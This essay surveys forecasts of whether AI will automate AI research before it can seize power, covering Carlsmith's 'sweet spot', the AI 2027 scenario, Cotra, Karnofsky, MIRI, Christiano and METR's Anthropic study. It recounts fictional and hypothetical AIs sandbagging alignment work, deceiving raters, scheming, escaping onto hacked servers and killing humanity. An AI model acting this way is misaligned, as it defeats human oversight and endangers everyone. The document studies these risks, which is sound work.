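# Will AI automate AI research before it becomes capable of seizing power?

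## The two milestones and why their order matters

AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems to do AI research and development, including writing code, running experiments and, eventually, deciding which experiments are worth running. Full automation means the work needs no human contribution. Takeover-capable AI is AI that could disempower humanity if it tried, given the defences in place at the time. Neither milestone has been reached, and people who study AI risk disagree about which will come first and how much time will separate them.

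The disagreement matters because some AI companies hope to hand much of alignment research to AI. Alignment research is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, and nobody yet knows how to do it for systems far more capable than people. The companies' plan requires a period when AI can greatly speed up this research but cannot yet take over, so that people can catch bad work, switch a system off and try again. Several years would allow many such attempts, but a few weeks might not be enough for even one.

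### Degrees of automation

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on automating AI research for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. The workshop report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), divides AI research into two jobs. Research engineers write the code for experiments, keep them from crashing, fix bugs and collect data. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing power ("compute"). So far, AI has helped most with the engineering. One participant from a leading company described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself.

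Toner and colleagues use "automation" for any use of AI that accelerates the research, from a coding assistant to a laboratory with no people in it. Forecasters need more precise thresholds, and the ones in the table come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The test for the Automated Coder follows *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), and the test for the Superhuman AI Researcher follows *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The compute limits and the jobs test in the last row come from the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

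| Threshold | Test | Compute limit |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | The leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | 5% of the company's compute |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | 1% for research judgement, on top of the AC's 5% for coding |
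| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States | Half of US AI compute must suffice for any tenth of those jobs |

A SAR differs from an AC mostly in research taste, meaning skill at choosing which experiments to run and drawing the right conclusions from them. An AC makes experiments quick to set up, but the company has limited compute to run them on, so its progress comes to depend on choosing them well. Until there is a SAR, people make those choices. TED-AI requires general competence. A SAR might know little about diplomacy or virology, and the AI Futures Project describes its own translation from research ability to general ability as very rough. That roughness matters for which milestone comes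 first, since a takeover would probably draw on skills unrelated to training neural networks.

The forecasting blog Planned Obsolescence uses a different definition. It counts AI R&D as fully automated when the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its rate of progress. A company could pass the SAR test but fail this one, because SAR compares AI alone with people alone. The company might prefer the AI even if its people, working alongside the AI, still added a great deal. The blog's author notes that changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast for somebody who expects powerful AI within a few years.

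Automating AI research could make that research accelerate itself. In 1964 the computer scientist I. J. Good predicted that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion". In the mechanism now called recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. If better algorithms can keep progress accelerating without more computing hardware, the result is a software intelligence explosion. Participants in the 2025 workshop disagreed widely on how likely such scenarios are, but most agreed that they are possible and worth preparing for. Toner and colleagues add that even without an explosion, automation lets people see less of how the research proceeds and gives them less time to react to its results.

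### Takeover capability has no fixed level

Whether an AI system can seize power depends on the world's defences as well as on the system's abilities. An AI that could copy itself out of a badly secured data centre might be stuck inside a well-secured one. In *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) counts AI systems as takeover-capable if they have any option for disempowering humanity that would succeed with non-trivial probability. They may lack one because they are too weak, because they do not act as agents with plans, or because people have blocked the options. He lists defences that would help: software with mathematical proofs of its security, monitoring for AI systems that operate without permission, tools that detect manipulation, and cheap diagnostics and faster vaccines against engineered diseases. AI labour could strengthen all of these, so progress towards automating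 AI research can delay the point at which AI could seize power as well as bring it closer.

Vulnerability also comes in degrees. Humanity is more vulnerable when a takeover has many workable routes, or when a few AI systems could carry it out without much coordination. Carlsmith criticizes arguments about AI risk for focusing too much on the extreme case, in which one system could easily take over by any of many routes.

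An AI's capability is separate from its motives, so an AI able to take over may never try, and one far too weak to take over may already be scheming. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a goal the AI's developers did not intend. A different danger, which Bales mentions in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, is that a group of people might use AI systems to seize power for themselves. Alignment research in the sense used here would do little to prevent this, because the AI would be doing what its users wanted.

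### Capabilities research and alignment research

AC and SAR are both measures of capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more capable. Alignment researchers do much of the same daily work, such as writing training code, running models on the same chips and reading through the results, so an AC should speed up both fields.

Capabilities research is easier to judge than alignment research. A computer can check whether a new training method raises scores on a set of hard problems, so developers can train AI systems on tasks of this kind. An alignment researcher wants to know whether a model that behaves well in tests would still behave well if it were much more capable and nobody was checking, and no score can settle that today. So AI could quite possibly become excellent at capabilities research while its alignment research remains mediocre, or of a quality nobody can establish.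 Carlsmith calls this worry "uneven capability arrival". A company could reach SAR without having an automated alignment researcher, an AI system that does alignment research at about the level of a good human.

### Carlsmith's two feedback loops

Carlsmith's essay is the fullest statement of why the order matters. It builds on a toy model from the previous essay in the series. In the model, each developer has a capability frontier, which is the most powerful systems it has built or deployed so far, and a safety range, which is the most powerful systems it could build or deploy safely. The task is to keep the frontier inside the range. Carlsmith names three "security factors" that affect this. Safety progress widens the range. Risk evaluation tracks the range and the frontier, and forecasts where the next step would put them. Capability restraint holds the frontier back when the next step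 would be unsafe.

AI labour can drive two feedback loops. In the capabilities feedback loop, more capable AI does more of the research that produces still more capable AI. In the safety feedback loop, people use the AI they can safely use to improve the security factors, which lets them safely use the next, stronger generation too. The safety loop has to outpace the capabilities loop or restrain it. If capabilities research runs on AI labour while alignment research still waits for human labour, Carlsmith expects the frontier to leave the safety range quickly, unless developers show a great deal of restraint. Restraint also has a drawback in the model, because the safety loop gets no stronger AI to work with while the frontier stands still.

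He calls the useful interval the "sweet spot". In this zone of capability and safety progress, frontier AI is capable enough to radically improve the security factors, provided people can get it to apply those capabilities, but it could not disempower humanity, given the countermeasures in place. Better countermeasures therefore make the zone larger.

Carlsmith thinks the sweet spot is a natural time for the world to use whatever willingness it has to slow down. An earlier pause mainly gives human researchers more time, and a later one leaves people working with systems that could already overthrow them. He does not press the point very hard, because early restraint might make later restraint easier by giving people practice and establishing working institutions. He also grants that a plan to race ahead and slow down only at the last moment deserves suspicion.

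Beyond the sweet spot is what Carlsmith calls the "spicy zone", where AI systems could disempower humanity and people rely on them to choose not to. Automated alignment research could continue there if earlier work on the systems' motives had been good enough. Carlsmith expects that anyone who builds superintelligent agents will eventually have to enter this zone, because he doubts that containment alone can control a superintelligence.

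He is unsure that the sweet spot will be much use. It may not exist, because by the time AI can help radically, it may also be able to take over. In a footnote, he allows that the takeover capability might even come earlier. The sweet spot may also be so narrow that fast-moving frontier AI passes through it before anyone gets much done. Or it may last a while but be wasted because people cannot get the systems to do their best work on safety.

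Carlsmith also sets out three core objections to his own proposal:

- **Evaluation failures.** People may be unable to tell good safety work from bad well enough to get good work out of AI systems that are capable of it.
- **Differential sabotage.** AI systems that want power may deliberately do worse on safety work than on other work, because they do not want the safety work to succeed.
- **Dangerous rogue options.** AI systems capable and empowered enough to help meaningfully may also be in a position to disempower humanity, so people would need to have made substantial progress on alignment before using them.

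Only the last of these is an objection about order. The other two would survive even a long interval, since an AI with no chance of taking over can still hand in poor work, and weak checking makes sabotage easier. He adds practical worries about too little time and too little investment, and takes up the whole list in a later essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*

Some critics hold that the plan has its steps in the wrong sequence. Carlsmith quotes Connor Leahy and colleagues, who wrote in 2024 that such strategies contain "an ordering error", because people need to achieve alignment before they can use AI safely and effectively. Carlsmith's reply is partly a comparison of costs. A sustained global pause would be very hard to arrange, and he thinks it would be foolish to give up on AI labour before anyone has made a serious effort to use it well. A commenter on the essay raised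 a different problem, and to my mind [... ]

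## Which milestone comes first, according to the main views

Several well-known writers expect AI systems to automate AI research first and to become capable of seizing power as a result. They disagree about how much time people would have between the two milestones and how much alignment research could be finished in that time. Others think there would be no usable time at all.

### Automation first, takeover soon after

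The most detailed story of this kind is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published in April 2025 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain concentrates on AI that is good at AI research, because faster research should keep it ahead of its rivals, chiefly the Chinese company DeepCent. The dates are uncertain, and the authors have since revised them. In their forecasting model, 2027 was the most likely year for the arrival of an AI that codes better than any human, but Kokotajlo and colleagues had personal medians between 2028 and 2030. They also thought the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold about five times faster or slower.

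AI 2027 measures automation with a progress multiplier. At a multiplier of 10, OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in ten weeks without AI.

| Date in the story | Research ability | Multiplier | Threat to human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human research engineers | 3 | If it escaped, it might survive and copy itself on hacked servers |
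| March 2027 | Agent-3 codes better than any human | 4 | It deceives people to get better ratings but does not plot against them |
| August to September 2027 | Agent-4 does AI research better than any human | 25 to 50 | It schemes, and it runs the company's cybersecurity |
| November 2027 | Agent-5 is far beyond the best human researchers | 250 | It outmanoeuvres the people who oversee it |
| December 2027 | Agent-5 is much better than people at every cognitive task | 2,000 | It could plausibly attempt a coup |

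OpenBrain's 200,000 copies of Agent-3 do as much coding as 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, but its research moves only four times as fast, because compute and research taste still limit it. OpenBrain then trains Agent-3 on whole research projects, and by June its best human researchers wake up each morning to another week of progress, most of it made by AIs.

The forecast estimates that human researchers alone would need about three and a half years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher. It assumes that the multiplier rises from 5 to 25 along the way, which shortens the step to about four months.

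Agent-4 is the first AI that can do all of AI research. Its training mostly rewarded success at hard tasks, and could enforce honesty only where someone could check the answers. Agent-4 ends up wanting to keep doing research and gaining influence, and it sees its instructions as annoying constraints. When OpenBrain has it design a successor, it does excellent alignment research for its own benefit, working out how to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4.

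OpenBrain's safety team notices that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its performance on some alignment tasks, as if it had been deliberately doing them badly. Tools for reading its internal states also show it thinking about deception and takeover at odd moments. The evidence is circumstantial, DeepCent is two months behind, and a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The story splits into two endings at this point.

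In the race ending, the committee votes six to four to continue. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which gives officials such good advice that they hand it more and more authority. By December 2027 it might manage a coup, but it holds back because people could probably still switch it off, and they have nuclear weapons and far more physical power than it does. Waiting a few years would also lose it almost nothing compared with the resources it hopes to reach in space.

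So it waits while people build its economy. It persuades the American military that China's AI is designing terrifying weapons, and the Chinese AI tells Beijing the same about America's. By the end of 2028, AI-run factories are producing a million robots a month. The two AIs then propose a peace deal in which a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, replaces them both. The public believes that Consensus-1 serves both nations, but it serves the two AIs. In mid-2030, when people have become an obstacle to its expansion, it kills almost all of them with biological weapons.

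Agent-4 had similar reasons for staying in its data centre. If somebody noticed that it had escaped, it would lose the trusted position that let it design the next system. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that a real AI might reason differently, for instance if it found a successor too hard to align or expected a company in a race to respond weakly.

In AI 2027, AI kills people almost three years after it automates AI research, but most of that time is useless to alignment researchers. AI 2027 describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had "any plausible chance" of controlling their future. That is nine months after coding was automated and four months after AI overtook people at all AI research, and the AI system Agent-4 was sabotaging alignment work for part of that time.

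In the slowdown ending, the committee votes six to four the other way. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that half a million copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, and questions isolated copies about their past work. The copies contradict one another, and their lies give OpenBrain enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, is still misaligned, but it has to reason in written English, so it cannot plot much without somebody reading its plans. Safer-1 speeds up research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4.

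The researchers test training methods on Safer-1 and read its reasoning to see which goals took hold. By January 2028 they have Safer-2, which is aligned. Safer-2 then helps oversee Safer-3, a more capable system whose reasoning people can no longer follow, and an aligned predecessor oversees each later system. AIs do most of the intellectual work, which takes about three months in the story. *AI 2027* says that hundreds of top human researchers would need many years to do it alone.

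This outcome depends on several things going right. Somebody has to catch Agent-4, and *AI 2027* calls it "very plausible" that nobody would. Safer-1's written reasoning has to reveal its real goals, and forcing it to reason in English must not slow it down too much. OpenBrain also needs a bigger lead, which it gets when the President effectively closes the advanced AI projects of five rival American companies and sells OpenBrain most of their computing power. Even then, according to *AI 2027*'s own summary, a small committee controls the resulting superintelligence, and the world depends on that committee's goodwill.

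The team does not recommend this path, which relies on three months going well. Rodriguez and Cox describe the team's later proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China ban runaway intelligence explosions and spend a cautious decade on alignment and related problems before superintelligence arrives in 2040. Larsen argued for a slowdown on that scale in Axios' *First look* (2026).

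Critics have criticized the violence and speed of the race ending. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) objects that only one side in the story gets "AI superpowers", and argues that a biological attack would be far less certain to succeed if the defenders also had advanced AI. That is a fair point about the attack, but the defenders would need AI they could trust, and by 2030 the people in the story have none.

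Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects slower progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AIs better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. The two also disagree about how reassuring it is that current AIs mostly seem nice. So far, the story's early dates look, if anything, too late. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) cites AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that AI was already speeding up research in November 2026 as much as it does in the story around March 2027.

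### One model, many copies

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Ajeya Cotra tells a simpler version of the story. A fictional company called Magma trains one neural network, Alex, on a great variety of tasks. Human raters score the results, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Cotra argues that an AI takeover is more likely than not if companies race to build the most powerful models they can, this kind of training is enough to produce an AI that can do science on its own, and companies take only basic precautions against takeover.

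Raters make mistakes, so Alex sometimes scores better by telling them what they want to hear than by telling the truth. A capable Alex would understand this and try to look good and safe to them, which Cotra calls "playing the training game". This behaviour does limited harm in the laboratory, and when people correct the bad behaviour they notice, Alex mostly learns which kinds get noticed.

Magma then puts hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of Alex to work on chips, robots and AI itself. Their discoveries pay for more copies and make each copy more capable, which leads to further discoveries. Cotra compares Magma's staff to somebody from 1700 watching a sped-up film of everything up to 2022. The staff can't judge individual decisions, so they reward the copies for crude signs of success such as rising profits. By then Alex can get more of whatever it wants by taking control than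 by pleasing people. If people catch and penalize an early attempt to take control, Alex is likely to become more patient.

Cotra's story has no period in which people could safely use the AI, because she assumes that Magma keeps developing its model until it could defeat humanity if inclined to. The AI that automates research is therefore dangerous from the start. She says she doesn't expect things to go this way. In her main picture, progress is slower, different models specialize, and companies train and deploy AI continuously over many years, which would give people weaker systems to learn from first.

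Cotra also responds to two hopes for avoiding the scenario she describes. Some people told her that honesty might be a simpler strategy for a network to learn than deception, so training would favour it anyway. She thinks it is dangerous to count on this when deception reliably earns more reward. Many safety researchers hope that companies will race until they reach a danger zone and then become careful, which is close to Carlsmith's proposal to save restraint for the sweet spot. Cotra is less optimistic because she expects somebody, perhaps an authoritarian government, to keep going and put pressure on everyone else.

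### Human-level AI in very large numbers

Cotra's colleague Holden Karnofsky argued in the same year that AI would not need to be smarter than people to defeat them. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, he asks whether AI systems would win if they attacked humanity, leaving aside why they might. He bases his answer on the fact that training an AI takes far more computing than running it.

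Using a forecasting report by Cotra, he supposes that the first human-level AI arrives around 2036. Training it takes 10³⁰ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ of them per second:

10³⁰ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁴ FLOP per second = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

The computing power used to create the system could therefore run about 300 million copies of it for a year. Karnofsky notes that this number is more than a hundred times the size of the American armed forces, and compares it with the world's working-age population of about five billion. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one.

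If a takeover required a vastly superhuman mind, automated research would have to come first, and people would have as long to respond as the AI needed to build that mind. Karnofsky argues that an AI able to replace a human researcher may already be capable enough. The two milestones would then differ in how many copies there are, what they control and whether they cooperate against people. Companies would have good commercial reasons to run many copies and give them control.

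Karnofsky accepts that people's ownership of the computers, and their ability to unplug them, would make things harder for the AIs, but he expects a large population of AIs to find a way round this. They could recruit human allies to rent servers and property, or pretend to work for a company while using its machines for themselves. He does not think that a balance of power between companies and governments would help if all their AIs cooperated. Keeping the number of copies small would not be a complete defence either, since one AI that hacked enough servers could start copying itself.

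The estimate depends heavily on its inputs. If each copy took ten times as much computing, the same budget would run about 30 million copies. *AI 2027* uses lower numbers still. Its 300,000 copies of Agent-4, running at 50 times human speed, amount to about 15 million human-speed workers, all better researchers than anyone alive. Even so, Agent-4 waits before trying to seize power. Numbers alone may not be enough to seize power while people control the buildings, the power supply and the weapons.

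In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Karnofsky has little sympathy for anyone who puts the odds of AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. He hopes that researchers will learn to read an AI's aims from its internal workings, that some AIs can check others, or that developers can build deliberately limited AI. Limited systems might, for example, imitate what a particular human would do, care only about the next few hours, or know a lot about alignment and little about human psychology. They might do a great deal of alignment research without being able to manipulate anyone, but he acknowledges that they might also do a great deal of research on making AI more powerful. In a competitive world, developers would have to choose to stay with the limited systems, so the period in which AI could do this research without being able to seize power would last only as long as developers remained cautious.

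### No usable interval

Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on AI risk for over two decades, believe that any AI able to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust. Yudkowsky argued this in *AGI Ruin* (2022), and he and Nate Soares did so again in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

The argument is roughly that aligning a superintelligence is a new and extremely hard problem. An AI that could solve it would have to understand how minds work, plan far ahead and foresee how a clever system might get around a safeguard. Those abilities would also let it deceive its supervisors. A weaker AI might be safe to use, but it could not solve the problem.

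MIRI also expects AI to spend very little time near human level. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals in a match to never losing to the strongest. If research ability develops like that, an AI about as good as a good human alignment researcher might be out of date before it finished a project. But because Go is a single skill, the example is little evidence of whether different skills arrive together, and MIRI's claim about the order of the milestones depends on that.

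An AI might be superhuman at research but poor at politics or military strategy, especially if its developers trained it mainly on code and experiments. It might also have the skill to take over but lack the access or resources. Agent-4 and Agent-5 are both in something like this position for part of 2027, so even a very pessimistic story allows for a gap between automating AI research and being able to seize power.

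That reply shows that there could be time between the milestones, but Agent-4 shows why that time might be wasted. Agent-4 could do the alignment research and could not yet seize power, but OpenBrain would have been foolish to believe its results. Whether people could use such an AI's work anyway depends on how well they could check it, which Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano have long disagreed about.

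### Alignment during the explosion itself

Paul Christiano, who heads the non-profit Alignment Research Center and once led alignment work at OpenAI, says his main short-term worry is that AI developers are automating their own work, which could rapidly increase the amount and quality of labour going into AI research (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). He thinks people would quite likely lose control of the systems at some point during a fast intelligence explosion. He had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board when he appeared on the podcast on 16 November 2026, but he was speaking as a private citizen.

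Christiano gave several probabilities that are easy to confuse. The one-year figures below come from the interview itself, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), and the three-year figure comes from EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026).

| Event | Period | Condition | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | One year | Development does not slow down | Maybe 1 in 3 |
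| AI takeover | One year | None | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| AI takeover | One year | Developers go at full speed, without precautions that would slow them much | Significantly more than 10% |
| AI takeover | Three years | AI companies take no proactive steps | Near 50% |

The 10% estimate includes scenarios in which developers slow down, while the one-in-three estimate is conditional on no slowdown, so dividing the first by the second would not give the chance that a superintelligence takes over.

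Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarizes the takeover Christiano has in mind. A swarm of AI agents inside a company gains effective control of the company and copies itself outside it. Billions of copies then take over the infrastructure that runs on the internet and finally overthrow the American government. Christiano also argued that an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could have skills that leave people very little chance of controlling it. If he is right, an automated researcher's lack of worldly experience would protect people less than the reply to MIRI suggests.

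Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms now. In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Constantin (2026) reports his argument that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of the companies' algorithmic work. If a company later slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal its models or methods and race ahead. Fixing the security would take months, possibly six to twelve. Christiano admitted that few people share his view, though he thought a pause reasonably likely if everyone at the two companies agreed on one.

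Christiano's point about theft is a strong reason not to save most restraint for Carlsmith's sweet spot, because a company whose secrets anyone can steal may no longer be able to pause by then.

By Patel's account, Christiano expects that grading AI systems' work better and fixing the ways they cheat in training will help align the next few generations of models. He gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and he hopes that AIs will find the solution during the intelligence explosion. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* relies on AIs in much the same way, except that OpenBrain first goes back to a weaker AI whose reasoning people can read.

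## How long the interval could be

The interval would be short if AI systems improved faster and faster once they did the research themselves, or if a good automated researcher needed little further improvement before it could seize power. Forecasters have a mathematical model of how fast AI would improve, but they rely mostly on judgement to estimate how much more improvement it would need, because nobody knows how capable an AI would have to be to seize power.

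### When automated research accelerates

Tom Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought, a research non-profit, developed the usual model in 2025. It tracks software capability, which is roughly how much AI a company can get out of a fixed stock of chips. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) uses a related measure called effective compute. This is the factor by which a team using the older algorithms would have had to increase its computing power to match a newer AI model, given about three months to adapt. An algorithm that gets the same result from half the compute counts as one doubling of effective compute.

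Improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The model expresses this with a number, r, which is how many times software capability doubles when the total research effort to date doubles once. If AI supplies all the effort and the hardware stays fixed, each doubling of software also doubles the speed of research. But the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last. Its length, compared with the one before, is therefore:

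2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

Progress accelerates only if r is above 1. The table is an illustration in which the first doubling takes three months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 4 days | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 1 month | 19 months |
| 1 | 1 | 3 months | 30 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 3.6 years | 160 months |

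Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better. If getting from automated research to a possible takeover took that much improvement, people would have less than a year at r = 2 and more than thirteen years at r = 0.7. At r = 2, the last five doublings would take only about six weeks altogether, so people would have the least time to use the later systems, which could be the most helpful.

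Davidson and Tom Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), put r between 0.4 and 3.6 when AI takes over the research, with a median of about 1.2. They estimated about a 60% chance that the explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. Their range for r allows for both a runaway explosion and a gradual slowdown, so the model is more useful for showing what the answer depends on than for predicting it.

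### Compute, data and the rest of the economy

The best-known sceptics are Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who worked at the research group Epoch AI before helping to found Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work. One of their objections is that researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so a million AI researchers sharing the same chips would spend much of their time waiting.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) uses a standard economic model in which labour and compute for experiments are equally important, so quadrupling labour while compute stays fixed only doubles the speed of research. If Davidson's model used the same weighting, r would have to be above 2 for progress to accelerate, and at the median estimate of 1.2 each doubling would take about a quarter longer than the last. This probably overstates the effect of fixed compute, because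 better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs and better researchers waste fewer experiments.

Erdil and Barnett also argued, in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), that research takes many skills besides abstract reasoning. An AI with all of those skills could also do much of the economy's other work, so they expect broad automation to come before any explosion in research. Broad automation coming first would give people more years before AI research is fully automated, but perhaps not a longer interval afterwards, because AI systems would by then be running much of the economy and would already have the access that an AI researcher confined to a data centre lacks.

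Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, debated Daniel Kokotajlo in November 2026. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%, mainly because they disagree about a software intelligence explosion. In Patel's transcript, Erdil says the feedback loop would have to continue through many orders of magnitude with roughly fixed compute and real-world data, and he doesn't think the evidence supports much confidence in that. Kokotajlo expects weaknesses such as AI's need for enormous amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly once AI does the research. For 2027, Erdil predicts AI that can beat any video game on Steam and fold laundry at about human speed. Both think even Erdil's probability is high enough to demand a serious plan.

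Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, partly answers the concern that the need for better data would hold back an explosion. He helped run a study of public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training, the stage when a model learns from huge amounts of text, than better designs did. Most of the gains from data came from filtering text better and generating synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers can do both without experts from other fields, so perhaps AI can too, and data may be less of an obstacle. Cindy Wu, one of his critics, replied that most of the work is turning vague goals into measures that an AI cannot game. Patel points to some measures that already exist, such as how well a model predicts new text or how fast it masters a new game.

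### METR's study of Anthropic

Much of this argument rested on theory until November 2026, when METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the study for 11 weeks. METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use.

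The main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The results depend a good deal on the analysis:

| Analysis | Progress since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

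The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the alternative analyses fit the data about equally well. The lower figure for all developers might mean that Anthropic's older models scored below their true ability, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. METR judged overall that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though the team was not unanimous and would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

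METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed a lot in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. One researcher described trying many ideas that people used to skip because each took a day or two to code, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

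A similar jump has happened before without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers started building reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new training method can evidently almost double the rate of improvement, so the benchmark trend alone is not enough to support the 80% figure.

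METR says it had such evidence, but outsiders can't see it. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of what the team found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, highlights METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, which is the part most relevant to Erdil's argument.

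Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it splits its compute between capabilities and safety. Knowing that split would help to show whether Carlsmith's safety feedback loop is getting a reasonable share of the new AI labour.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this little weight, but Cotra shows that it is compatible with overall progress only doubling. If overall progress has doubled while training compute has grown no faster than before, algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. If experiments and labour matter equally, that takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner, which brings her rough estimate to ten times. Because the calculation assumes that experiments and labour matter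 equally, it cannot confirm that they do.

News of an acceleration can also reach the public late. In August Anthropic published a document saying that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. Brinsa reports that the private version called it plausible that the speedup was already more than twofold, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A three-month delay would take up half of a six-month interval.

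### From a doubled pace to a forecast of 2027

The AI Futures Project had been revising its forecasts since it published *AI 2027*. The original timeline model relied partly on METR's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete about half the time. One version assumed that each doubling of the horizon would take 10% less time than the last. A pseudonymous physicist, titotal, objected in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) that such a curve reaches infinity on a date that barely depends on how capable AI is at the start. If the first doubling takes five months, infinitely many doublings fit into 50 months. Eli Lifland accepted some of titotal's criticisms but defended the general shape of the curve. He argued that an AI that could do anything a person can do would have no maximum task length, so the horizon has to grow faster than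 exponentially at some point.

By August 2026 the project had largely come to agree that the measure was a poor basis for forecasts. Lifland and colleagues wrote that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses", one being that an Automated Coder might not correspond to any finite horizon. They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. The new method shortened their forecasts only slightly.

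METR's study greatly shortened these forecasts. Lifland and colleagues concluded in November that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise be. Simple arithmetic gives about the same number, since a pace of 1.9 times the old one is an increase of 0.9, and adding 80% of that increase to the old pace gives roughly 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. The new figure put the world five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*.

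They then estimated in several ways when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive:

| Method | Predicted arrival of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in extra speed-up per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
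| Keep only the runs of their full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

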